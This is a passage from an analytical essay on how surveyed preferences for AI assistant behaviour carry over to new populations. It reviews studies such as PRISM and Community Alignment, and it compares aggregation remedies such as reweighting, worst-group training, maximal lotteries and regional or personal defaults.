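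The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, as well as groups of 100 who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then looked up that model's ratings from the whole US sample and from its non-male, non-white and younger members.

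Small groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider sample rated poorly. This was mostly due to chance, and would happen even if everyone in the country had similar tastes. The makeup of the group also mattered. Groups of 100 men chose models that satisfied the US sample less than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. For any level of satisfaction, a mixed group had at least as good a chance of reaching it. Drawing raters from one part of the population tended to lower everyone else's satisfaction.

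Groups of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better than mixed groups for the whole US sample, but worse for its non-white members. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the all-white groups were better.

Even the right raters could not have found a model that suited most people. The most popular model in the US sample won about 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but in most of those conversations people preferred another model. The UK results were similar.

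This experiment is partly a test of transfer, since one group's choice applies to another group. However, the groups chose among existing models, and nobody trained a model on their ratings. Kirk and colleagues also warn that their samples were too small to be representative in ways they had not measured. And because participants chose their own topics, men and women may have preferred different models either because they wanted different answers or because they asked different questions. The experiment doesn't show which, and a developer would need new raters to fix the first problem but new prompts to fix the second.

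Topic clearly had some effect on the rankings. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those without a set theme, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia than it did overall. Random groups of 100 people also produced noisy rankings, so I would not read much into any single shift.

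The same difficulty affects a comparison between PRISM and Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while some small open models did much better. The raters were different people, but they also had different incentives and asked about different things, with more coding in Chatbot Arena and more controversial topics in PRISM.

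Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how important it was that an AI reflect their values or culture. The average rating was 54 out of 100, and answers varied widely. Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy at 89 on average.

### When an average follows the majority

These groups picked the option with the highest average rating. Under that rule, a small change in a minority's size can greatly change how the minority is treated. Suppose group A makes up 70% of a population and group B makes up 30%. Members of A rate one model 70 and another 66, while members of B rate them 50 and 64. The second model has the higher average, 65.4 to 64.

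If only members of A choose, they pick the first model, which gives each of them 4 points more than the second and each member of B 14 points less. The first model is also chosen when everybody takes part if B shrinks to 20% of the population, because it then averages 66 and the second averages 65.6. The choice switches when B's share falls below about 22%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the remaining members of B are just as unhappy with the first model as before.

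Researchers were studying how to combine many people's moral views before chatbots became popular. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) mentions two projects from 2018, the Moral Machine experiment by Awad and colleagues and a study by Noothigattu and colleagues. These examined what people wanted self-driving cars to do in hypothetical moral dilemmas and how to aggregate the preferences of a large population. In 2023, Feffer and colleagues raised concerns about whether such aggregation is fair and stable in a varied population.

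### Five countries with similar spreads

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to see whether the sharpest disagreements run between countries. The polling company YouGov matched each national sample to the country's adults on age, gender, education and region. This makes the survey a much better test of disagreement between countries than PRISM, whose participants outside the US and UK came from small samples of online workers.

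The 60 prompts covered everyday uses of a chatbot, such as asking for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 of them, nearly always in a language of their country, and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balanced position between them.

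Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The scales explain much of the variation between cultures in the survey.

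For everyday prompts, the scales did not explain variation between the five countries. In each country, people's scores centred on the balanced position and spread widely in every direction. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompts weren't political. The survey behind the scales asks about God, abortion and national pride, topics few people consider when asking for a wedding toast. A developer therefore can't assume that a known cultural difference will show up in what people want from an assistant. Agreement about wedding toasts is also weak evidence that two countries would agree on the voting-age question.

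I have two doubts about how alike the countries really are. The first concerns the default response, which Zhang and colleagues left out of the main analysis because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values and would have skewed the scores. Its popularity varied a good deal:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default response |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 61% |
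| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

If people chose at random among the four responses, 25% would pick the default. The default answer of an American model suited Americans best and Indians least. Translation may explain part of the gap, although half of the Indian participants read the responses in English. Leaving out the default removes most of the American choices but only about a third of the Indian ones, so the remaining choices could look more alike than the populations are.

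The second doubt is that some of the spread within countries is probably noise, because each person's scores come from few answers. A participant saw about 14 prompts that used the two scales, or seven per scale if they were evenly divided. After removing the default choices, a typical American's score on each scale would come from about three choices. If those three were picked at random from the two ends and the middle, their average would differ from the exact middle about three quarters of the time. Measuring how much of the spread is noise would take more answers per person.

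### What the participants never saw

For their survey, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 generate responses that reflected different values, then picked three for each prompt by hand. Developers usually draw several responses from a model at random, which can completely hide a disagreement.

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, raters choosing among four of them have no way to show that they wanted a religious one. Two populations that differ on this point would then appear to agree. A reward model trained on the first might pass a test on the second, because the test would include only answers they agree on.

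To find out how common this is, the researchers sampled responses to the everyday prompts from 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a combination that matched only 41% of participants' scores. On average, a set of four randomly drawn responses included a traditional one 15% of the time and one that reflected survival values 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

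The researchers then tested whether the missing responses affect training, using the prompts from PRISM. A language model played a rater who always prefers one kind of value, such as traditional values. With randomly drawn responses, fine-tuning barely moved the assistant towards that value, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly half of comparisons, as expected by chance. The results were similar with PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same language model chose the training responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the data but doesn't measure anyone's satisfaction.

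Zhang and colleagues used varied responses to collect a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. Researchers could train a reward model on one country's comparisons and test it on another's. The varied responses make it less likely that two countries would seem to agree only because the options were too similar.

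### Testing a rubric on new raters

The rubrics written for each prompt in OpenAI's survey allow a more direct test of transfer, because people who did not help write them later judged responses that the rubrics could score. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants, recruited 297 new people from 31 countries, and tested 140 of the 986 prompts.

The test also needed new responses, because the original participants had written their criteria after seeing the old ones. For each prompt, a language model took the response the crowd had ranked highest and rewrote it in two ways. One version incorporated up to three criteria from the full rubric. The other was rewritten the same number of times, but only for helpfulness and clarity. Participants ranked these two versions and the original.

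In both groups, participants preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The researchers also combined the individual rankings into one ordering per prompt and checked how many pairs each rubric put in the same order. The full rubric matched the combined ordering on 75% of pairs and the core rubric on 76%, or about 2.3 of the three pairs for each prompt. These two figures compare the rubrics, not the two groups. Returning participants made up 70% of the sample, so if the researchers pooled everyone, the combined ordering mostly reflects people whose views had shaped the rubrics.

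Whether 60% is a good result depends on how often raters agree with each other. If people divide 60 to 40 on a pair, no score can predict more than 60% of their choices. Suppose the majority on every pair is 70%. A rubric that gets 75% of pairs right would then match individual choices

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60

of the time. Two randomly chosen raters would agree with each other 58% of the time, so the rubric would predict a person's choice about as well as another person's choice would. Hitzig and colleagues show the measured agreement between raters as a line on a chart but don't give the number in their text. They do report that the rubrics predict choices much better when the gap between two scores is large, and hardly better than chance when it is small.

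The similar results for old and new participants are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because all three versions of an answer started from the crowd's favourite. If that was a balanced overview, the two rewrites probably were too, and a newcomer who wanted a refusal couldn't choose one. The original survey had offered four responses that represented different opinions. On those, the full rubric matched the crowd's preferences on only 61% of pairs and the core rubric on 58%, even though the same crowd had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two sets of figures directly because the responses differed so much, but I think the lower figures are more relevant to a developer whose new users may want a different kind of answer.

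An average over 140 prompts can also hide reversals on a few of them. Suppose the rubric predicts 62% of the returning participants' choices on every prompt. Among the newcomers, it predicts 65% of choices on 126 prompts and 35% on the other 14. Its overall success rate with the newcomers is also 62%, but on those 14 prompts their choices mostly go against the rubric. These might well be the prompts about religion or sex, where a mismatch would matter most.

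The second group was also too small to test the rubrics on any particular country. Its 297 people came from 31 countries, fewer than ten per country on average. Each person saw at most 20 prompts, so a typical prompt had at most about 42 new raters, or one or two from each country.

The newcomers, like the original participants, had chosen to take part. People who sign up for online studies may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours, so testing a rubric on a second group of volunteers can only show that it works for new volunteers. To learn whether it works for everyone else, a developer would have to reach people who don't normally answer surveys, for example by drawing a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply.

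### Asking the same people again

Two surveys can also differ because the same person may answer differently on different days. Boerstler and colleagues studied this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a moral question unrelated to chatbots. Thirty people took part in their first study and 82 in their second. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants judged 60 pairs of fictional patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

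When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, individuals also answered it consistently. In the second study, people chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial pairs, and on average 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. A person's answers to two surveys would differ more often than that. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time and each answer is independent of the last, their answers on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time.

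Few of these changes were misclicks. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They were less consistent on pairs they found difficult, which are presumably the pairs on which a developer most wants the public's input.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more people, analysing 404 participants who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and least often when almost every detail favoured the same patient. Only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions, so those analysed may have been more conscientious than most.

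The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Mistakes at a constant rate would not produce this pattern, so some people probably changed how they made decisions. Some came to rely on fewer details about the patients. For others the changes looked random, perhaps because of tiredness or lapses of attention. AI models trained on these choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and the errors for the least stable participants grew over time.

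Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow a change of mind that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. This is sensible, but a developer can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it shouldn't matter, or may just be tired and want to finish the survey.

A survey's overall result can stay stable even when individual answers are unstable. If 60% of people prefer one patient and everyone mistakenly picks the other patient 15% of the time, measured support for the preferred patient is 57%, because most of the mistakes cancel out. But if only people in the majority make mistakes, and they do so 20% of the time, support drops to 48% and the result reverses. Boerstler and colleagues measured individual answers and did not test how much the collective result changed.

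Unstable answers can also make two populations with the same preferences look different. Suppose 70% of people in each of two countries prefer the overview to a refusal. People mistakenly choose the option they don't prefer 6% of the time in the first country and 20% of the time in the second, where the question is less familiar. A large survey would find 68% support in the first and 62% in the second. Repeating some questions to the same people, as both kidney studies did, would help a developer judge how much of such a gap comes from inconsistency. Both studies lasted about two weeks, so repeating questions over a similar period would not reveal a change in values over several years.

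### Two populations and two models

None of these studies ran a whole procedure, from recruitment to training, on two populations and compared the resulting models. Kirk and colleagues describe a similar experiment as the ideal version of theirs, in which researchers would train models on feedback from different groups, such as 100 American men, and measure how satisfied other groups were with each model. They considered this beyond the scope of their paper and let the groups choose among existing models instead.

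Such an experiment would need both populations to rate both models. Suppose the average ratings, out of 100, came out like this:

| | Rated by the first population | Rated by the second population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on the first population's input | 70 | 60 |
| Model trained on the second population's input | 66 | 64 |

The first model's rating falls from 70 to 60 when the second population rates it, but that population gives its own model only 64. Running the procedure again with the second population would therefore gain 4 points. The other 6 might come from weaker performance in another language, or from people who give lower scores in general. A developer who tested only the first model might attribute all 10 points to the mismatch in values. If the second population had rated both models 60, the first specification would have served it as well as its own, however much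 the two populations disagreed in the survey.

The researchers would also have to train each model more than once, because two training runs on the same input can produce models that people rate differently. If such runs typically differ by 3 points, a 4-point gain between a single pair of models would be very weak evidence of a real improvement.

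## Which corrections and alternative rules carry over better?

If a specification suits a developer's new users badly, the developer can run the whole procedure again with them. That costs money and takes months, and the population may change again before it finishes. Cheaper remedies either correct the old answers or replace the aggregation rule with one whose result depends less on who took part. Most of these remedies help mainly with one kind of population change.

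### Reweighting the old answers

If only the mix of groups has changed, the developer can count some people's answers more heavily than others'. Each member of a group gets the weight

w = (group's share of the target population) / (group's share of the sample)

Suppose a survey had 1,000 participants, 700 of them under 35, but only 60% of the target population is under 35. Each younger participant then counts as 0.86 of a person and each older one as 1.33. The weights work in a vote count, in the Borda score and in reward model training, where they multiply the loss on each comparison.

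In the earlier example, where 70% of raters but only 60% of users ranked a refusal first, weighting the raters to match the users would have made the reward model favour the overview, as if it had been trained on the users. But the developer would need to know each rater's ranking. Usually it knows only their age or country, and has to assume that people of the same age or country think alike in both populations.

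Reweighting also costs precision. Survey researchers estimate the loss with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Reweighting the 70 to 30 sample to 60 to 40 leaves it as precise as an unweighted sample of about 955 people, but reweighting it to 10 to 90 reduces that to about 370, because 300 people now supply nine tenths of the result. The margin of error on an evenly divided question rises from about 3 percentage points to about 5. The loss of precision is much greater when a group that was rare in the survey is common in the target population. With 10 older participants out of 1,000 and a target population that is half older, the effective sample is about 40 people. The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes that opinions vary as much in one group as in the other.

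If a group of newcomers was absent from the survey, its share of the sample is zero, so no weight can correct for its absence. Leaving the group out and scaling up the others amounts to assuming that the newcomers think like the average participant.

Even when every group took part, the correction can predict the wrong majority. Suppose 60% of people under 35 in the surveyed country prefer an overview to a refusal, and 40% of older people do. The developer wants to launch in a country where 80% of adults are under 35, so it predicts 56% support for the overview. If only 45% of the younger people there want an overview, and 40% of the older people do, real support is 44%. More data from the first country would make the developer more confident in the wrong prediction.

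*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested a form of reweighting in a simulation with two groups, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed mainly in size, this came close to the best method tested. When the groups were equally large but had different preferences, it had no effect, because every comparison got the same weight. Researchers could easily test reweighting on real people with the Community Alignment data from five countries. They could reweight four countries' comparisons by age, gender and education to match the fifth, and check whether predictions for the fifth improve.

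### What a random sample guarantees

Reweighting corrects a sample with the wrong mix of people. If the sample is properly random, the developer can prove something about the population it came from. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models each observation as a random person paired with a random question, where important questions are more likely to be drawn. The developer picks the allowed specification that agrees with the most observed answers.

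For yes-or-no questions, Qiu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed specification's rate of agreement in the sample is within ε of its rate in the whole population. This requires at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

observations, where c is a constant that the theorem leaves open. V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of specifications is. It is the largest number of questions on which the allowed specifications can give every possible combination of answers. The bound has to cover every specification because the developer picks the winner after seeing the answers, and a specification that wins on one sample probably owes part of its lead to luck. It follows that the chosen specification's agreement in the population is within 2ε of the best that any allowed specification achieves.

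The formula does not include population size, so a random sample of a given size is as informative about a billion people as about a million. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many observations, and a more flexible set of specifications requires more observations. Because c is unknown, a developer can use the formula to see how the requirement grows, but not whether 1,000 participants are enough. Qiu also assumes independent observations, but in OpenAI's survey one person could answer up to twenty prompts. Twenty answers from one person provide less information about the public than one answer each from twenty people.

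The guarantee holds only for the population and the questions that the developer sampled from, but the developer can calculate how far a change in population could move the result. Suppose the chosen specification agrees with 70% of the old population's answers, and newcomers then make up a quarter of the users. Overall agreement could range from 52.5%, if the newcomers disagree with everything in the specification, to 77.5%, if they agree with everything. A larger sample of the old population would reduce ε but would not narrow this range.

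Arrow's theorem also limits sampling when a question has three or more possible answers. If the developer allows every possible ranking as a result, no sample-based method can satisfy all three of these conditions for every population. The first two are versions of the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The third, convergence, requires the method to settle on one order for any two answers as the sample grows, unless the public is evenly divided between them.

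Qiu shows that this conflict disappears for some restricted sets of allowed results. Black and Sen avoided Arrow's theorem by restricting the rankings people can hold, but a newcomer's ranking may not fit that restriction. A restriction on the results still holds when new people join, because the developer enforces it, but it also prevents the public from choosing anything the developer has excluded. If the developer allows only one specification, the conflict disappears completely, but a survey can't change the result.

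### Protecting the worst-off group

Reweighting requires the developer to know the new mix of groups. Worst-group methods don't, because they choose the option whose least satisfied group is as satisfied as possible. Suppose group A makes up 20% of a population and group B the other 80%, and the developer has to choose between two specifications:

| | A approves | B approves | C approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
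| Specification X | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Specification Y | 90% | 60% | 50% |

Before C arrives, X wins because its lowest approval in any group is 70%, while Y's is 60%. X will keep the approval of 70% of the population no matter how the shares of A and B change. Overall approval is an average of the groups' approval rates, so it can't fall below the lowest rate. Ramesh and colleagues make the same point about training, where minimising the loss of the worst-off group is equivalent to minimising the loss under the worst possible mix of the known groups.

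Then group C joins and makes up 1% of the population. X's lowest approval in any group drops to 20% and Y's to 50%, so Y wins, even though X has 69.5% approval across the whole population and Y has 65.8%. Someone who cares most about the worst-off may accept this. But a group of 1% has changed the result for everyone, and it would have done so even at 0.01%. A method that is completely stable when known groups grow or shrink can be very unstable when a new group appears.

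*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to reward models. A single reward model trained on everybody learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data, so the method trains a separate reward model for each group. If nobody recorded the groups, it starts with several models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats. The method then trains the assistant in small steps, each aimed at whichever group currently gets the lowest reward.

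In the main experiment, GPT-4 played the raters, who belonged to two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 70% of the choices of the group that later became the minority. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, the figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. An assistant trained with the worst-group method beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. For an assistant trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 55% and 45%.

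Part of that gap probably arises because the worst-group method appears to have had equal amounts of data from both groups. A single reward model with equal amounts reached 56% and 52%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each of these figures has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The fall in the reward model's accuracy is more convincing than the ranking of the methods.

The method is also weakest for small groups, as *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found when it repeated a smaller experiment. The majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the method served it about as well as the majority. With less, the minority's separate reward model had too few comparisons to learn from.

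One proposed method learns a set of shared traits from everybody's comparisons, then learns a few weights for each group, which measure how much its members value each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20% over the older method. It could also make adding a new group easier, since a small survey might be enough to estimate the group's weights. However, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The model can therefore represent a group that combines the known traits in new proportions, but it would have to relearn the traits to represent newcomers whose preferences don't match any such combination.

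Deciding who is worst off is also difficult because a group's comparisons show only the differences between its scores. If we add 10 to every score in one group's reward model, the model fits that group's choices exactly as well as before, but the group now looks better off. The developer therefore has to choose a common scale, and that choice can determine which group the method protects.

Ramesh and colleagues compare how well the assistant's training fits each group's choices. This avoids the problem, but the measure also depends on how divided each group is. Even with perfect predictions, the average loss is 0.69 for a group that splits 55 to 45 on every comparison and 0.33 for one that splits 90 to 10. The method would keep concentrating on the more evenly divided group, even though more training could not improve the fit.

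They tested their method on real opinions, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained a small model to prefer each country's most common answer over a randomly chosen alternative. Compared with ordinary training, their method improved results for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. But the prompts specified which country's answer to give, so the model did not have to find one answer for everyone. The researchers also trained and tested on the same five countries.

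The groups can also be topics instead of people, which protects against a change in what users ask about, though the protection may be small. In the earlier example, 80% of people preferred a direct assistant to a reserved one on technical questions, and 35% did on personal ones. The direct assistant wins under the worst-topic rule because its lowest support is 35%, compared with 20% for the reserved one. But if only a fifth of questions are technical, its overall support is just 44%.

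*MPO* (2025) points out that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable. *TPO* (2026) notes that worst-group methods usually treat each group's preferences as fixed. These methods therefore offer no protection if people in a group change their minds, or if its newer members differ from those the developer surveyed.

A developer can also aim for a compromise between maximising average satisfaction and maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Its objective has a setting that adjusts this compromise, and weights that give chosen groups priority. It shows that maximising the average can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget could have met everyone's, and that suitable weights can prevent this. The mathematics does not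 determine the weights, so the developer has to make a political decision about which groups to prioritise.

### Choosing by lottery

Worst-group methods may still settle on one answer, but in a population with a Condorcet cycle, every answer loses to another by majority. A maximal lottery chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it by majority on average. In the earlier cycle, 35% of people ranked the options RNO, 33% NOR and 32% ORN. R beats N by 34 percentage points, N beats O by 36, and O beats R by 30.

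In a cycle of three options, the maximal lottery picks each option with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here add up to 100, so the lottery gives a refusal 36% of the time, an overview 30% and an opinion 34%. Against a policy of always refusing, the lottery draws the overview 30% of the time and loses by 34 points, and it draws the opinion 34% of the time and wins by 30, so the two cancel out exactly. The same happens against always giving an overview and against always giving an opinion. If the population has a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it.

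Nash learning from human feedback uses pairwise preferences, without scores, to train an assistant towards such a lottery. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the assistant competes against versions of itself. Training aims for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time against any opponent.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2016) proves that maximal lotteries treat merged electorates consistently. If two electorates separately get the same lottery, the merged electorate gets it too. Margins add up, so a lottery that nothing beats in either electorate can't lose in the two together. Maximal lotteries also treat groups of similar options consistently, and under a few technical conditions they are the only rule that does both. For rules that don't use chance, the two requirements conflict.

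This softens the conflict between reinforcement and majority rule less than it may seem to, because two countries with different cycles will almost never have exactly the same lottery. In practice the guarantee mostly covers countries that share a Condorcet winner, and every majority-based rule already handles those. When the public with the cycle merged with an equally large one whose members held the rankings RON and ORN, a majority of the combined public preferred O to each alternative. Under maximal lotteries, the assistant would refuse 36% of the time in the first public, always in the second, and never in the two combined.

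A small change in one population can also make the lottery's probabilities jump if it ends a cycle, although they change gradually within the cycle. If 49% of people hold RNO and the rest divide equally between NOR and ORN, the lottery picks R 49% of the time, N 2% and O 49%. If the share with RNO rises to 51%, R beats both other options and the assistant always refuses, about twice as often as before.

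The welfare guarantee is stronger. Nash learning's worst-case distortion is the lowest possible with one comparison per rater, and Halpern and colleagues report that this still holds when a penalty of any strength keeps the assistant close to its old behaviour. Distortion is then measured against the best assistant that moves no further from that behaviour. The practical advantage may be modest because Oko and colleagues found that reward models also do well when raters compare the kind of responses the assistant already writes. For both methods, the bounds apply to the population that supplied the comparisons.

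Many people would object to leaving an AI's values to chance. Two users could ask the same question about the voting age, and one could get an opinion and the other a refusal only because of the draw. A defender of the lottery can reply that assistants already write their answers partly at random. Also, for any fixed answer, about two thirds of this population would prefer one particular alternative, while under a lottery no group loses every time.

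But people can ask again. If each attempt has a 36% chance of refusal, only about 5% of users who try three times would be refused every time, so the lottery would not preserve the refusals that 35% of people wanted most. The developer could prevent this by drawing once per user and keeping the result, but that would make the unequal treatment permanent. Chance is a poor basis for deciding whether an assistant refuses a request or takes an irreversible action, but it is easier to defend for matters such as tone or which of several views an overview presents first.

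### Giving each view its share

A maximal lottery gives minorities no weight whenever there is a Condorcet winner, even one with 51% support. Proportional methods give each view a share of the answers that roughly matches its share of the population. Hollender and Kraiczy mention one such proposal, population-proportional preference learning by Kim and colleagues, who infer from pairwise comparisons how large each group of like-minded people could be.

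Comparisons give only an upper limit on the share of people who rank R first. Everyone who ranks R first prefers it to each alternative, so their share can't exceed R's lowest share in any comparison. In the population with the cycle, the limits are 35% for R, 33% for N and 32% for O, which equal the actual shares of people who rank each option first. A simple proportional rule chooses each option with probability proportional to its limit.

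When the share with RNO rises from 49% to 51%, this rule raises the chance of a refusal from 49% to 51%, while the maximal lottery more than doubles it. Proportional methods therefore suit a population whose mix changes gradually, as long as the developer keeps the estimates up to date. But the ceilings can be too high. In the population with 45% RNO, 20% NRO and 35% ONR, N has a ceiling of 55% and gets 41% of the answers after scaling, although only 20% of people rank it first.

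Proportionality can make an assistant do things that most people object to. If 5% of people want the assistant to insult politicians and everyone else objects, a strictly proportional assistant still does so in 5% of the relevant conversations. The developer needs a separate limit on which behaviors are allowed, because a proportional rule can't provide one.

### Reward models that keep the disagreement

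Developers can also represent disagreement without immediately deciding how to resolve it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A response that everybody finds mediocre and one that half the public loves and half hates may have the same average score, but the second has a much wider range. The paper argues that developers should include such differences in what they specify rather than average them out as noise.

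Halpern and colleagues describe a calibrated ensemble, a small set of reward models weighted to match how the public splits on each comparison. If 55% of people prefer R to N, models with 55% of the total weight should score R higher. Suppose 55% of people rank three options in the order R, N, O, and the other 45% rank them N, O, R. Two models, one for each ranking, with weights of 55% and 45%, would reproduce the split on every pair of options. A single Bradley–Terry model can't do this. The method doesn't need demographic labels or require sorting the raters into groups first.

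Reweighting such an ensemble when the population changes can fail badly, because the ensemble may have learned the wrong set of rankings. Different sets of rankings can produce the same comparisons but lead to different winners once the shares change, as the earlier populations with 50 to 50 splits on every pair showed. For the weights to be meaningful in a new population, the developer needs several linked answers from each person, or labels that connect the models to real groups.

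An ensemble also leaves open what the user sees. Halpern and colleagues list several options: showing several responses side by side, combining them into a consensus statement, following the model that best fits the user's stated preferences, or choosing a model at random for each conversation. Showing several responses works for a question about the voting age but would make no sense for a decision such as whether to delete a file.

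### Several specifications

Regional defaults are the most direct answer to a change in the mix of countries. If one country wants refusals and another wants opinions, each can have its own default instead of both getting an overview that neither chose. A change in the number of users in one country then doesn't affect the other. Minorities within each country still have to live with the local result, and a new country still needs its own survey.

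Setting a separate default for each country also leaves less data for each one. OpenAI had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. A third were in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 in each of the other countries. A survey of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Countries with similar answers could share a specification, but the developer would need enough data to identify them. Brodkey and colleagues face the same trade-off when they let an assistant respond differently to different groups.

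Personal defaults take this idea furthest by giving each user their own. Training one model per user would take far too much data, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that place everyone's preferences in a shared space with few dimensions. A new user's place in that space can then be estimated from a handful of answers. This handles newcomers better than any other remedy here, provided that the data used to build the space included people with similar tastes. It can also adapt when someone changes their mind, if the assistant keeps learning from their choices.

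People don't always want an assistant that agrees with them, and may be worse off if they get one. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A preference from one setting may also be wrong in another. A single personal profile isn't enough for the person who wanted an overview on her own phone and a refusal on a government site.

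Some questions still need one answer for everybody. If a user asks for help finding a neighbour's private address, the neighbour has as much at stake as the user, so the user's settings shouldn't determine the answer. The same is true of help with weapons or fraud. An assistant also has to follow some common rule when it takes part in a conversation between people with different settings, or negotiates with one user on behalf of another. And someone has to choose the defaults for users the developer knows nothing about, and decide which defaults users may change.

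A developer can leave tone, length and the treatment of political opinions to regions or individuals. Every problem with changing populations still applies to the few rules that must be the same for everyone, but the developer can spend its survey budget on those rules and ask more people about each one.

*TPO* distinguishes changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts, and in the preferences of people within a group, and finds no earlier training method that protects against all three. It proposes one that prepares for the worst case within limits around the existing data. This may cover moderate changes of opinion among people the developer has surveyed, but it gives no reason for confidence about a public whose views lie outside those limits. In the table below, only remedies that collect new answers can handle a group that nobody has surveyed.

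| Remedy | The mix of groups changes | An unsurveyed group joins | People change their minds | Questions or contexts change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighting | Works if the new shares are known and views within groups stay the same | Fails | Fails | Can reweight topics that the survey covered |
| Random sampling | Needs a new sample | Covers newcomers only if the developer samples them | Needs a new sample | Covers only the kinds of question sampled |
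| Worst-group methods | Work for any mix of known groups | Fail, and a tiny group can reverse the result | Usually fail | Work for any mix of known topics, perhaps with low support |
| Maximal lotteries and Nash learning | Need new shares, and the result can jump | Keep a lottery that both publics already share, but need the newcomers' answers | Need new comparisons | Ignore exact copies of an answer, but not near-copies |
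| Proportional methods and ensembles | Adjust gradually once the shares are updated | Need the newcomers' answers | Need new comparisons | Need comparisons from the new context |
| Regional defaults | Unaffected by the relative size of regions | Need a survey of the new region | Need a new survey | Need answers from the new context |
| Personal defaults | Unaffected | Need a few answers per person and a suitable shared space | Can follow the user's new choices | May carry a preference into the wrong context |

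## Who should be counted, and when should the public be asked again?

Every aggregation rule starts from a list of people, and somebody has to decide who is on it. A developer can't avoid that decision by holding a vote, because somebody would first have to decide who can vote.

Suppose a developer has 60 established users and 90 newcomers, and asks whether the newcomers should have a say in the specification. If only the established users vote, 42 say no and 18 say yes, so the newcomers stay out. If the newcomers vote too and all say yes, they get in by 108 to 42. Both results follow majority rule, and each electorate votes to keep its own membership. Each electorate can also vote for the other's membership. Suppose 36 of the established users want to include the newcomers, but only 30 of the newcomers do, perhaps because the rest would prefer a specification of their own. The established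 users then vote 36 to 24 to include everyone, and everyone together votes 84 to 66 to leave the newcomers out.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that designers have to make three decisions before any collective procedure for setting AI values starts: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). People can use the procedure to revisit these decisions later, but its initial setup determines how they do so. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

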